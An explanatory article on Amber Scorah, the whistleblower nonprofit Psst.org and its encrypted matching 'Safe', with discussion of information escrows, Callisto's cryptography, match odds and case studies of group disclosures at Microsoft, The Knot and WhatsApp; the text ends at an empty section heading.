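# Amber Scorah, Psst.org and collective whistleblowing by AI and tech workers

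## Amber Scorah's work and her case for speaking out

Amber Scorah is a Canadian-American writer and activist who builds organisations for people who want to reveal something they have learned at work. She co-founded Psst.org, or Psst, a nonprofit where technology and government workers can deposit a concern in an encrypted online safe and find out whether someone else has raised a similar one. By 2026 she and one of her Psst co-founders had started a second group, Back Channel, which aims to connect AI workers with organisations that try to hold AI companies to account. She also wrote a memoir about leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses.

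A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work, whether to a regulator, a journalist or the public. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, gives the usual reason for protecting them, which is that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the government or the public hears of it, but fear of retaliation keeps them quiet. Retaliation is punishment by an employer, such as dismissal or a lawsuit, for raising a concern. Whether a punishment counts as retaliation or ordinary discipline depends on what the worker disclosed and to whom, and companies interpret this in their own favour. According to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, Meta dismissed about 20 people who had passed internal material to the press, and took a former executive to court over her memoir.

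Many workers have also signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information about an employer. Technology firms and other private companies began using NDAs in the 1970s to protect algorithms and designs. About a decade later, according to American University's *Never Cease, Never Desist*, employers began extending them to anything that might hurt the company, including misconduct. The article cites an estimate from the *Vanderbilt Law Review* that NDAs bind more than a third of US workers.

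Besides fear of their employer, potential whistleblowers face a first-mover problem. Suppose five engineers each believe that their company has hidden a failed safety test. Any of them would back up a colleague who spoke, but the first to speak would have no corroboration and would be easy for the company to single out for punishment, so they all wait for someone else to begin. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who was the source of the Uber Files in 2022, admits he held on to his evidence for many months because he was waiting for other worried colleagues to step forward. He later joined Psst's founding board.

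### From missionary to publisher

Scorah grew up in Vancouver as a third-generation Jehovah's Witness. She did not go to college, which the religion discouraged, and she married an elder. She tells the rest of her story in *Leaving the Witness* (Viking, 2019). According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, the couple left for Taipei in 2005 and then volunteered to preach in Shanghai, where the authorities could have deported them for it. There she found a job on a podcast, met a man online, and began to question what she was teaching. After her infant son died on his first day in childcare, she led a campaign for parental leave that, by Back Channel's account, united Republicans and Democrats and changed New York State law.

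Scorah's work with whistleblowers began at Lioness, a New York company that helped people publish accounts of mistreatment at work. Tech Worker Handbook's *Media*, a guide to the press that drew on Lioness's experience, lists Ariella Steinhorn as founder and chief executive and Scorah as partner and president. Later biographies call Scorah a co-founder. From 2019 the company worked with hundreds of people. Its staff checked and corroborated a source's account, found an employment lawyer to deal with the NDA, and then placed the piece with a newspaper or published it on Lioness's own site. Lioness did not charge sources and covered its costs with paid publicity work for corporations and nonprofits.

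Steinhorn had started out in corporate publicity, and she told American University that powerful people sometimes "respond more to a PR crisis than a law crisis". The best test of this theory came on 30 September 2021, when Lioness published an open letter from 21 current and former employees of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company. They alleged sexism, too little attention to safety, and the silencing of people who tried to put things right. Only Alexandra Abrams, the former head of employee communications, gave her name. She broke her NDA to do so and went on television the same day. Dozens of major outlets covered the letter. The format let the other 20 contribute without being named, which eased the first-mover problem for most of the group, but Abrams still carried the public risk.

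### Psst and Back Channel

Scorah founded Psst in September 2024 with Rebecca Petras, a former journalist, and Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer. Petras and Gibson had both worked at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, where Gibson ran the protection programme. Psst opened for submissions on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. *Whisper Networking* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that seed money came from the Silicon Valley Community Fund, a regional charity, and from individual donors whom the team declined to name. Later in 2025, according to Semafor, Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers who worked for free, or for a share of the proceeds if a worker took legal action.

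The founders of Psst.org give different reasons for starting it. Gibson describes a case during the war in Gaza, when three people at Meta each had part of the information about how the company was moderating posts. Two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group. "The story never came out," she told CJR. Petras argues that a handful of whistleblowers will never bring out enough information to hold companies accountable, so a support organisation has to make it possible for many more people to come forward. Scorah talks mostly about how much the individual worker has to bear.

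It is unclear whether Scorah still works at Psst. In June 2026 Psst's *About US* listed her as co-founder and director, and did not list Petras among the staff. The page had been updated to introduce that summer's legal fellow, but it still listed a board member's book as due in 2025, so parts of it were out of date. *Amber Scorah*, her contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, describes her as co-founder of Back Channel and says she "previously" co-founded Psst, which could mean that she has left Psst or only that she co-founded it first. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) suggests that she has left, since it mentions "a nonprofit supporting tech and AI whistleblowers before that". Her main work has probably moved to Back Channel while she keeps a title at Psst, but that is an inference from job descriptions.

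Back Channel was still forming in the spring of 2026, and its three parts were only planned. The Codex would be a shared knowledge base, run with the help of AI, where organisations could see what others had already done and funders could see what nobody was doing. A second part, also called Back Channel, would privately introduce people who need each other. The example on the group's site is a researcher who has a hypothesis but no way to find the insider who could test it. Through the Change Channel, funders would choose projects run jointly by several organisations, so that those organisations stop competing for the same small pot of money.

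Only the private introductions have much to do with whistleblowing. The site promises to make them "privately, securely, and behind the scenes" but does not explain how. An insider with an NDA would want to know who checks the identity of the person they are introduced to, and who keeps a record of the meeting.

### What the Jehovah's Witnesses taught her about silence

Scorah's account of her old religion largely describes how a group keeps unwelcome information from its members, mainly by expelling people. In Fresh Air's *'I Couldn't Continue On'* (2019), a radio interview with Terry Gross, she said the elders would announce from the platform that a named person was "disfellowshipped", without giving a reason. From then on, no Witness, not even a relative, could greet that person. The elders did this to her when she was about 18. She earned her way back by sitting in the back row at meetings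 while nobody spoke to her, and at the time she thought she deserved it.

The religion treated people who stopped believing more harshly than people who broke a rule. In Maria Shriver's *Woman Leaves Jehovah’s Witness to Find Her Truth*, Scorah says its publications and talks called them "apostates" and "mentally diseased", and she describes this vilification as "a form of information control". If members are too frightened to talk to someone who has left, or to read what she writes, the leaders decide what everyone hears. Members also suppressed their own doubts. On a panel recorded in Harvard Divinity School's *Abuse of Power in Alternative and Emerging Spiritual and Cultural Organizations* (2021), Scorah said that when everyone around you treats a doubt as irrelevant, "you tend to just tamp it down".

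Living in China loosened the faith's hold on Scorah, more or less by accident. Because the religion was illegal there, Witnesses met once a week instead of five times, and they had to befriend people before preaching to them. She made her first friends outside the faith. As she taught in Mandarin, she began to hear her doctrine as her students heard it, and some of it sounded absurd. Outsiders had told her for years that the Witnesses were wrong, but she had learned to treat this as lies. She began to take the criticism seriously only when it came from an outsider she trusted.

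She lost her marriage, her missionary work, nearly all her friends and most of her family when she left. She was 33, alone in a foreign country, with no degree and no career. For years afterwards, a thunderstorm could make her think that Armageddon had come. When the memoir appeared, thousands of readers wrote to her, many to say that they felt less alone. She told the Harvard Divinity School panel that their letters made her feel less alone too.

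In the *Fresh Air* and Shriver interviews, Scorah does not describe Psst as a secular version of all this or compare employers to the elders. At Harvard she spoke more generally about groups that start with good intentions, grow a bureaucracy, and end up serving "the survival of the organization", but her example was the Witnesses. The moderator credited another panellist, Margaret Smith, with the point that any community, including a workplace, can develop the habits of a high-control group. Scorah advised anyone thinking of joining such a group to distrust the group's own answers and ask people who have left. She did not extend this advice to workplaces, but a job applicant could also use it, unless a broad NDA prevented former employees from answering.

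The comparison does not hold in detail. An employer pays its staff, who took the job as adults and can resign without being cut off from their parents. Companies are also entitled to keep some secrets, such as customer data or an unfixed security flaw, and a worker may have a real duty to keep those confidential. The Witnesses' ban on talking to former members protected nothing of that kind. The remaining similarity is small. In both places, a person with doubts has trouble finding out whether anyone else shares them.

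### Her arguments for disclosure

Scorah has made her case in opinion pieces and brief interview remarks, and it changes with the audience. She wrote the earlier arguments with Steinhorn for executives. "Got Whistleblowers? Good.", in the technology news outlet The Information, notes that Silicon Valley employees are already speaking out about bullying bosses and toxic culture, but also about fraudulent promises and damaging products. It tells leaders to use this dissent rather than suppress it, because "dissent is good for business".

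The argument works only if complaints give leaders information that they lack and would profit from having. That is often true of complaints about a bullying manager or a faulty product. It is much less clear when the harm falls on outsiders and the company makes money from it, because a dissenter may then be right and still be bad for business. A worker who thinks an AI company is releasing a dangerous model on a profitable schedule is in that position, and appealing to the company's own interest will not help them much.

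Their second piece in The Information, "Take a Hard Look at the Nondisclosure Agreement", appeals to consistency instead. Ifeoma Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks had worked at Pinterest, where they believed they were paid less than white colleagues. They said they also faced racist comments, and then retaliation when they complained. (Pinterest did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.) Both had signed NDAs on leaving, and both went public anyway, risking a lawsuit and their future in the industry. Scorah and Steinhorn call such people "conscientious objectors". They argue that a company that professes fairness but uses a contract to hide unfair treatment is contradicting its own values, and that its leaders could easily change the contract.

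They also make an argument about reciprocity, borrowed from former employees of the Weinstein Company. In 2017 those employees admitted they were breaching their NDAs, but said their boss had already broken his obligation to provide a safe place to work. This moral argument seems right for both #MeToo and pay discrimination cases, but it supports narrowing NDAs rather than abolishing them, because a firm can be sincere about its values and still keep its source code secret.

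By 2025, at Psst, Scorah was speaking about the workers themselves. Many people make mistakes, she told CJR, because they "didn't realize they were whistleblowers until it was much too late". Someone who is only uneasy about a project does not take precautions. They may write to a reporter from a work laptop, and by the time they think of themselves as a source, the employer already has the record. Therefore, before Psst shows visitors the page where they can write anything, it asks whether they are on a work device or network and tells them how to switch to a personal one. The Tech Worker Handbook guide had similarly warned that early mistakes can have serious consequences later.

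Another argument is that each person need contribute only a little. Someone who deposits a concern can ask Psst to notify them if anyone else makes a related deposit, which in Scorah's words lets people help "without having to take it all on their shoulders". They may know only one line of code or the existence of a secret department, and Psst tells them that they need not "go full 'whistleblower'". This approach is useful at technology companies, which, Semafor notes, increasingly split information up so that no single employee sees all of a potential harm. But a piece of information like this is only useful if other people deposit the related pieces, and the person who deposits it cannot know whether they will.

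Scorah also thinks waiting makes for better journalism. Psst collects details first and approaches a reporter when the story is "a little bit farther along than just another tip in the wild", choosing someone who specialises in the subject and whom the team trusts. Reporters with crowded inboxes have good reason to prefer this. But the process takes longer, and Psst's staff decide when a story is ready and who gets it. Lioness had the same power over its sources' accounts, and in both cases the worker has to trust the intermediary's judgement as well as its security.

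### What she has said about AI

Scorah has said little about AI in particular. She does not mention it in her remarks to CJR, and the text on the Psst and Back Channel sites is unsigned and attributable to the organisations. Her fullest signed statement on AI is the April 2026 article she wrote with Petras for the policy site Tech Policy Press, which is more about who gets consulted on AI risk than about the risk itself.

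Scorah and Petras were responding to Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model it had built but withheld because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic brought in 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations to prepare defences. Scorah and Petras call the warning "laudable, and warranted", but object that the list included no labour union, civil society group or AI accountability organisation, although a large attack would have consequences well beyond computer security. They anticipate the reply that a cybersecurity problem calls for cybersecurity experts, and answer that the companies were treating a technical problem in isolation from its effects on people. They also put part of the blame on the accountability field, their own, which they say is too new, fragmented and short of money to demand to be included.

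They write that insiders still come forward, but that recent disclosures "have not put any meaningful brakes on AI development" and, with few laws behind them, "lose teeth". This is a significant admission from two founders of a whistleblowing nonprofit, and it is in tension with Petras's earlier view that the main shortage was of people willing to speak. If disclosures change little once they are out, having more of them will not be enough.

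They propose coordination as the remedy. They want funders to pool money for joint projects, and civil society to write a single playbook for accountable AI, modeled on Project 2025, the conservative movement's policy plan. For insiders, they propose secure channels to state attorneys general, journalists and litigators, with less risk of exposure or job loss, and something more useful for departing employees to do than publish a resignation letter. These proposals closely match the three parts of Back Channel, so the article is partly a prospectus for it. The proposal about insiders is the most concrete, because attorneys general, unlike newspapers, can open official investigations. They support the general claim that coordination works by saying that every successful movement of the past century succeeded because people came together, but people also came together in many movements that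 failed.

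## How the Psst Safe stores and matches concerns

The Psst Safe can keep a worker's concern sealed until it matches another deposit about the same organisation and the same kind of concern. Psst calls this an information escrow, a general term for an arrangement that releases a report only when a set condition is met. A worker deciding whether to use it would want to know who can open a deposit before it has a match, and how likely a match is.

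### One engineer's deposit

Along with its warnings about work devices, Psst tells Safe users that their employer may already have logged the visit if they are on a work network, and that even their own phone is unsuitable if it has an employer's app on it. A reporter who tried the process for GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* found the reminders relentless.

A worker writes down what she knows and can tag it with her employer, her department and the type of concern. She can then ask to speak to a lawyer now, anonymously if she prefers, keep the deposit sealed unless somebody else leaves a similar one, or save it as a dated private record in case she wants it later. GIJN reported towards the end of Psst's first year that the private record option did not work yet, but the Safe's instructions listed it by December 2025, and Psst was still offering it in August 2026.

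Psst aims to reply within three business days if a user asks for a lawyer, according to *Safe*, its page about the service. The AI Whistleblower Initiative confirms in its directory entry, *Psst*, that Psst charges no fees. The initiative adds that Psst gives priority to AI and other technology cases and tries to refer people it cannot help.

If a depositor decides to wait, Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. When another deposit has the same tags, a lawyer decrypts both to see whether they concern the same thing. The lawyer then contacts each person separately to discuss their options, without telling either who the other is or what the other wrote. TIME reported in its January 2025 coverage of the launch that Psst introduces the two only if both consent. They might then go to a journalist or a regulator, start a lawsuit, or drop the matter.

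A depositor consents to decryption earlier than Psst's publicity suggests. On its main site, Psst tells visitors that if there is a match for their information, they can choose to have it decrypted and sent to the lawyers. Under the Safe's instructions, however, the lawyer decrypts the information first and contacts the depositor afterwards, and anyone who makes a deposit agrees to this. A lawyer may therefore have read her deposit before she hears from anyone.

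### Information escrow and Callisto

The theory behind the Safe was first developed for sexual harassment. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that a victim could leave a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only if someone else accused the same person. They point out that going first is dangerous, and that a victim may also be unsure whether what happened to her was wrong until she hears that others objected to it too. This doubt must be common among tech workers who have seen only part of a project. An escrow can also improve the evidence, because people can't copy an earlier complaint they haven't seen.

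But an escrow can backfire, because some people who would have complained openly will make a deposit instead, and it may never be released. Ayres and Unkovic built a simple model of a university where a professor might harass up to four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 5% of those victims would use it instead, and so would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. They guessed these numbers after informally asking professors and students. The escrow raised the chance that the university would investigate a harasser from 27.3% to 31.2%. About three quarters of the deposits were never matched, rising to 97% when the model required three complaints instead of two. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly without an escrow, adding one slightly reduced the number of investigations.

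On this reasoning, an escrow suits places where most people keep quiet and several of them know about the same wrongdoing. A large AI company with strict NDAs probably fits. An escrow doesn't help a sole witness, which is why Ayres and Unkovic wanted depositors to keep the right to go ahead alone. Psst's offer of an immediate lawyer also helps sole witnesses.

Gibson told GIJN that the Safe was loosely modelled on Callisto Vault, a system for survivors of sexual assault at US colleges. Callisto, the nonprofit that runs it, began in 2011 and at first worked through universities. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, anyone with a ".edu" email address has been able to use it since October 2023. A survivor enters something that identifies the attacker, such as a social media account. If another survivor enters the same account, a lawyer contacts each of them separately.

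Callisto's engineers wanted to keep even that lawyer out until there was a match. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe how they did it. With help from a secret stored on Callisto's key servers, the survivor's computer turns the attacker's identifier into two numbers, *a* and *k*, which define a straight line:

*y* = *ax* + *k*

Everyone who names the same attacker gets the same line, but each survivor's computer deposits a different point on it, encrypted so that only the lawyer can read it. The number *k* is the key that unlocks the reports. Countless lines pass through a single point, so one deposit does not reveal *k*. Two points fix the line. As a toy example, the point (1, 10) alone is no help, but adding (2, 13) shows that the slope is 3 and that *k* is 7. (The real numbers are far too large to guess.)

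Some evidence suggests that people will use a system like this. Callisto reported that users of its early university version were six times more likely to report an assault, though people who sign up for such a tool may already have been more willing to report. Callisto's *Our Impact* says that the current version has matched survivors on opposite coasts and found some attackers named by three or more people. Without it, these strangers would have had little chance of finding each other.

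### Who can read a deposit

In the version of the Safe now in use, Psst's lawyers can decrypt deposits before there is a match. TIME reported at the launch that a lawyer had access to the decryption key and that an adversary could sue Psst to get it. Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer on Psst's founding board, said in 2026 that the keys stay locked until there is a match. Her account agrees with the Safe's instructions if she was describing how the lawyers treat deposits whose owners have chosen to wait, and not a technical barrier like Callisto's. In May 2026, Psst was asking depositors to answer questions so that its legal team "knows whether to unencrypt your deposit", which leaves the decision with people. Gibson told TIME that she wanted a later version to remove her from the process, "so that even I don't see it unless there's a match".

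The lawyers also see the tags before any match, because they search by tag. In a department of four people, the tags alone might come close to identifying someone.

A deposit depends heavily on legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications between client and lawyer from forced disclosure, so Psst has anyone who wants to be contacted, now or after a match, confirm that they are seeking legal advice. The rule fits a private dated record less well, because the person saving it has not asked anyone for advice. Psst's main site describes information in the Safe as privileged in general, while the Safe's instructions link privilege to choosing to be contacted. Someone who plans to store a record for a year would do well to ask a lawyer first whether privilege would cover it.

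Rajan and colleagues did not want Callisto to rely on privilege alone. They reasoned that if an employee held a working key, a subpoena could force Callisto to make that employee use it. So they gave the keys only to outside lawyers, whose communications with survivors are privileged, and made the keys useless before a match. Psst's lawyers also have privilege, but Psst lacks the safeguard of keys that don't work before a match. TIME points out that privilege only protects against opponents who respect legal norms. That is a real limitation for a service that also invites government workers to report on their own government.

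Psst built the Safe on Hush Line, an open-source tip line from the nonprofit Science & Design. The Safe runs in a web browser, so depositors have to trust both their own browser and the server that hosts the site. A compromised server could send them a page that copies their words before encrypting them. TIME judged this marginally riskier than Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and depositors had to move to an app like Signal for any follow-up conversation anyway. Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, told TIME that it meets an important need but has "some security and usability tradeoffs".

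Gibson accepts these limitations but replies that the status quo is riskier. She says that too few people are willing to sacrifice their careers for the public to depend on them, and that their number is shrinking. This is a good answer for a worker who would otherwise email a reporter from the office or say nothing. It is less convincing for a worker who would otherwise call an outside lawyer on Signal. That worker would get privileged advice without storing her story in a shared database, and the Safe would add only the chance of a match.

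### The Harvard prototype

In 2025 Psst worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on a design that would stop anyone, including Psst's lawyers, from reading a deposit early. As Nora Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, describes it, the worker's device encrypts the report so that only the intended recipient, such as Psst, can decrypt it. The device then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to independent servers run by different organisations. Each server holds its fragment until enough reports about the same company and subject have arrived, then releases it to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the report.

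The recipient needs only some of the fragments. Suppose there are five and any three are enough. (One way to arrange this is to replace Callisto's straight line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.) Someone who breaks into two servers gets nothing usable, and if two servers fail, the other three can still deliver the report. The number of fragments is separate from the number of workers who have to come forward. The recipient sets the number of workers, which could be two.

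Even if three server operators colluded, they would recover only an encrypted report, which they could not read without the recipient's private key. Someone who obtained Psst's key in court would still need fragments from three other organisations. This protects against lawsuits much better than privilege alone, as long as the servers are independent. If one court could give orders to three of the operators, or one cloud company hosted all five machines, much of this protection would be lost.

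The lab also explored trusted hardware, a sealed-off part of a computer's processor. The processor encrypts the data used there so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and the worker's device can check which program is running there before sending anything. A matching program could then compare deposits without any person seeing them. But the worker has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws. She suggests using hardware from several manufacturers and combining it with the fragment system, so that no single company's mistake exposes everything.

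The lab's prototypes also let depositors prove where they work without giving a name.

Automatic matching can miss related concerns and pair unrelated ones, and better encryption will not fix this. In the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, two reports match if they have the same company and the same issue type, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". Survivors using Callisto can identify a perpetrator by an exact phone number, but a concern about an AI company has no equivalent identifier. If two engineers reported the same hidden safety test, one under "fraud" and the other under "AI safety", the system would never connect them. Two other people might both choose "AI safety" for concerns about unrelated projects, and a lawyer would notice the mismatch only after opening both deposits.

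None of this was in use by December 2026. Psst had been telling reporters since its launch that automatic matching was coming. In mid-2026 it was still advertising for a freelance engineer to spend about three months on the next build, which would include trusted hardware and a better way to authenticate depositors. On 4 December its page about the Safe still listed pattern recognition across encrypted deposits under "upcoming versions".

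### Use so far, and the odds of a match

Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, 55 of them through the beta version of the Safe. Gibson told GIJN that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. So in its first year, Psst operated mainly as a free legal service. Gibson said the matching system had found at least one match, which she could not describe. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year and more use of the matching function, which she said Psst needed to publicise. Psst does not appear to have released figures for the second year.

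The number of depositors matters more for an escrow than for an ordinary advice line, because a single deposit cannot produce a match. Suppose that *n* people at a company share a concern and that each deposits it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least two deposits is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

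If 20 people know about a problem and each has a 5% chance of making a deposit, the chance of a match is about 26%. Doubling each person's chance to 10% more than doubles the chance of a match, to about 61%. Matches are much less likely in small teams. If only five people know about the problem and each has a 5% chance of making a deposit, the chance of a match is about 2%.

Someone who has already made a deposit has a better chance of a match, because she needs only one of the others to deposit too. In the group of 20, her chance is about 62% if each colleague has a 5% chance of depositing.

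The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to submit a concern, which is probably false. Colleagues talk to each other, and a bad product launch might lead several of them to submit concerns in the same week, while the dismissal of a suspected leaker might frighten all of them away. The formula also assumes that everyone chooses the same tags. It is still a useful guide to what Psst should do next. Fifty-five submissions spread across the technology industry and government will produce few matches, but the same number from three or four AI companies could produce many more. Psst would probably gain more from becoming well known inside a few companies than from being slightly known across many.

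### False and planted reports

An escrow can make false complaints safer to file as well as true ones. Ayres and Unkovic point out that a malicious complainant may feel safer complaining alongside others, just as an honest one does, and that two people who have agreed on a false story may be harder to catch than if they had complained openly. They also worry that people will deposit invented complaints to find out whether anyone has made a real one.

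Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that fishing already happens at Callisto, where assailants often enter their own social media accounts into the matching system, presumably to learn whether a survivor has named them. The lawyer therefore has to check that each report is genuine before doing anything else, and Callisto tells survivors about a match only after that review is complete.

An employer could try the same thing with Psst. A company's security team might deposit a made-up concern about its own product. If a lawyer then contacted them about a match, the company would learn that at least one other employee had made a deposit, even if the lawyer named nobody. Requiring proof of employment would not prevent this, because the person making the false deposit does work there.

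The best available safeguard against false deposits is a lawyer who reads them skeptically. Ayres and Unkovic recommend that an escrow's operator be free to read matched deposits and refuse to act on any that seem to be in bad faith, and that it keep its methods of checking people secret. Psst's lawyers are well placed to do this because they read both deposits before they contact anyone. If one looks doubtful, they can hold off on contacting that depositor and speak to the other first. Trapp says Psst's fieldwork found little risk of outsiders posing as insiders at big technology companies and government agencies, and that lawyers or journalists would weed out spurious reports later. That seems right about pranksters, but a company looking for a leaker has inside knowledge and a much stronger motive.

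Planted reports would also weaken the main promise of the Harvard design, that nobody reads a report unless a colleague shares its author's concern. A false deposit with the right tags would count towards the threshold and unseal a genuine report that had no real match. Only Psst's lawyers would see that report, so the employer would not learn what it said.

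## Whether workers who disclose together fare better

Jennifer Gibson told TIME she had noticed that whistleblowers who came forward as a group tended to fare better than those who came forward alone. Psst argues that collective disclosure, in which two or more insiders bring related information forward together, should make them safer from retaliation and produce a fuller account, which is therefore more likely to change something.

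Gibson expects groups to be safer because a company cannot immediately tell who supplied the information, "so they can't go after one individual". The members also have each other to talk to when former colleagues stop speaking to them. She expects groups to get better results too, telling GIJN that employees now hold "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle", so someone has to combine what they know. She was more guarded with GIJN than with TIME, and said Psst was "hoping" for greater safety.

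### Three sources at Meta and no story

Gibson told CJR about the Gaza moderation case as an example of insiders failing to find each other. Three people at Meta went to three different places and no story appeared, so Meta had no published allegation to answer. Gibson did not say that Meta punished any of the three.

This somewhat supports the idea that a fuller account has more effect, but it rests on one short remark. Gibson did not explain why the story failed. Perhaps each reporter had too little to publish, and pooling the information might have given one of them enough. But editors also drop stories because the documents prove less than the source believed, and combining three weak sources doesn't necessarily solve that problem. Pooling would also have required two of the three sources to give up a contact they already trusted.

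### Microsoft's contracts with oil companies

In September 2024 The Atlantic published an investigation by Karen Hao into Microsoft's sale of AI to oil companies. Futurism reports that Microsoft offered them algorithms to predict the best places to drill, while promising to become "carbon negative" by 2030. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Pushes AI For Climate Solutions While Marketing To Oil Giants*, many of Hao's documents had also gone to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a whistleblower complaint.

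Accounts differ on who the whistleblower was. TIME says Psst represented "a group of former Microsoft employees", while Psst's *Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI* names only one, Holly Alpine. Both are probably right, because several people supplied information and Alpine became the public face. Hao spoke to dozens of current and former employees, and Drilled, a climate news outlet, describes Alpine as one of the faces of an employee campaign inside the company. She had pressed the issue for years, and in 2021 she and Will Alpine sent Microsoft's leaders an eight-page memo, according to REDD-Monitor's *Microsoft won’t save the planet*. Gibson did not tell TIME how many people Psst represented.

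The anonymity that Gibson described therefore protected the rest of the group much more than it protected Alpine. Microsoft also could no longer dismiss the former employees. Current employees who spoke to Hao had more to lose, but they are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what happened to them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had defended the contracts by arguing that more productive oil companies could help with the move to clean energy. "If we stop engagement, what's the benefit?" he asked. Former employees told Drilled that staff pressure had done much to bring about Microsoft's 2020 climate goals, but getting the company to give up oil contracts was far harder. In Fortune (2024), a co-founder of the employee group similarly expressed pride in its part in strengthening Microsoft's pledges and dismay at the company's core business. Acting together seems to have worked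 best where it did not threaten a large source of revenue.

### The Knot

Jennifer Croom Davidson, Rachel LaFera and Cindy Croom Elley had worked a combined 58 years in sales at The Knot, which sells advertising to wedding businesses. In *Wedding site The Knot hides a dark side*, they say that after the company relaunched its website in 2015, many ads ran in the wrong place or not at all. They allege that managers kept selling premium space that did not exist, had support staff move the ads to less valuable pages, and still counted the full value of the contracts as revenue.

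This case is the best evidence that several insiders can produce a fuller account than one, because neither the saleswomen nor the junior support staff could have explained the whole scheme alone. The saleswomen could see that ads were missing, but managers told them these were flukes. Early in 2017, the support staff confessed that executives had ordered them to change the placements.

It is also evidence against the claim about safety. Many people complained inside the company, and by the women's account it retaliated anyway. One of the women lost a bonus for being a "squeaky little wheel", and a senior executive grabbed one by the forearms. Managers took the support staff into rooms one at a time, threatened them with legal trouble, and got some to sign statements that they had acted on their own. More than half of the national sales team was soon gone, and the women believe this was because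 of what the team knew.

The Knot Worldwide, which has owned the business since a 2018 merger, replied that an outside law firm had investigated at the time and found claims of widespread misconduct unfounded. It added that federal regulators did not pursue enforcement on these allegations and that the senior leaders involved were no longer with the company.

The three women went public in July 2023. They had not signed NDAs in return for money, which left them freer to speak than many of their colleagues. They told JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, that they also hoped to improve whistleblower law and expose the misuse of NDAs. Lioness published their essay more than a year before Psst existed. Psst later reposted it and says it helped the women, whom The New Yorker went on to profile.

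In August 2023, Levine and Nieva reported in Forbes that some troubling practices remained. The New Yorker then interviewed more than 70 current and former employees, almost all anonymously, and found more than 200 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 2018, according to PetaPixel's *The Knot Accused of Selling ‘Fake’ Leads to Wedding Photographers* (2025). A group of vendors filed a proposed class action in April 2025, according to Mealey's *Wedding Planning Website Accused Of Selling Vendors Deceptive ‘Leads’* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley asked the FTC to investigate The Knot and said his office had received nearly 200 complaints, according to Scripps News' *Senator calls for federal investigation of wedding website The Knot* (2025).

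It is hard to say how much of this the women caused. Vendors were complaining to the FTC five years before the essay appeared. The vendors' lawsuit is also mainly about fake customer enquiries, whereas the women mainly alleged that ads were missing or misplaced. The essay probably led national reporters to cover the company, and they then found many more witnesses.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

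Attaullah Baig acted alone and under his own name. In September 2025 he sued WhatsApp's owner, Meta, alleging that it had fired him that February for reporting security failures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), he said that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day. In January 2024 he had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the problems, and that November he reported them to the SEC. He told Zuckerberg about the SEC report in December and lost his job less than two months later.

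A WhatsApp spokesman called the suit a "familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance makes distorted claims. Another denied that Baig had been head of security and said he was an engineering manager with several directors above him. Gibson, one of Baig's lawyers, produced emails in which Meta employees called Baig head of security. Psst also advised Baig on how to disclose and, GIJN reports, found him an employment lawyer who would take the case at no cost to him.

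Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report certain kinds of corporate fraud. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed his claim but allowed him to refile it. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). The dismissal did not settle whether his security allegations are true. Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta has asked the court to dismiss it permanently. Meta argues, among other things, that Baig still has not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

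A colleague who had heard managers discuss his SEC filing could help a great deal to establish what they knew. Colleagues could not have hidden his identity, because he had been complaining to his bosses under his own name for years. More witnesses would not have changed the March ruling either, because it depended on whether the law covered the kind of report he made.

Another WhatsApp case shows that courts may give little weight to unnamed witnesses. In July 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a privacy class action because the plaintiffs relied on unidentified "whistleblowers" without showing how those people knew what they claimed, as National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026) reports. This is a problem for groups that disclose together and hope to sue, since GIJN found that the vast majority of Psst's new clients want to stay anonymous. A regulator or reporter can question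 a source in private, but a complaint has to state facts that the defendant can answer.

As far as Psst has disclosed, none of these four cases came from a match in the Safe. The Meta sources, the Atlantic article and the Knot essay all came before the Safe opened. Baig may have contacted Psst through the Safe, but Psst describes giving him only legal and publicity help. Gibson has mentioned at least one match without describing it, so the public cannot judge how matched depositors fare.

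### AIWI's review of 22 cases

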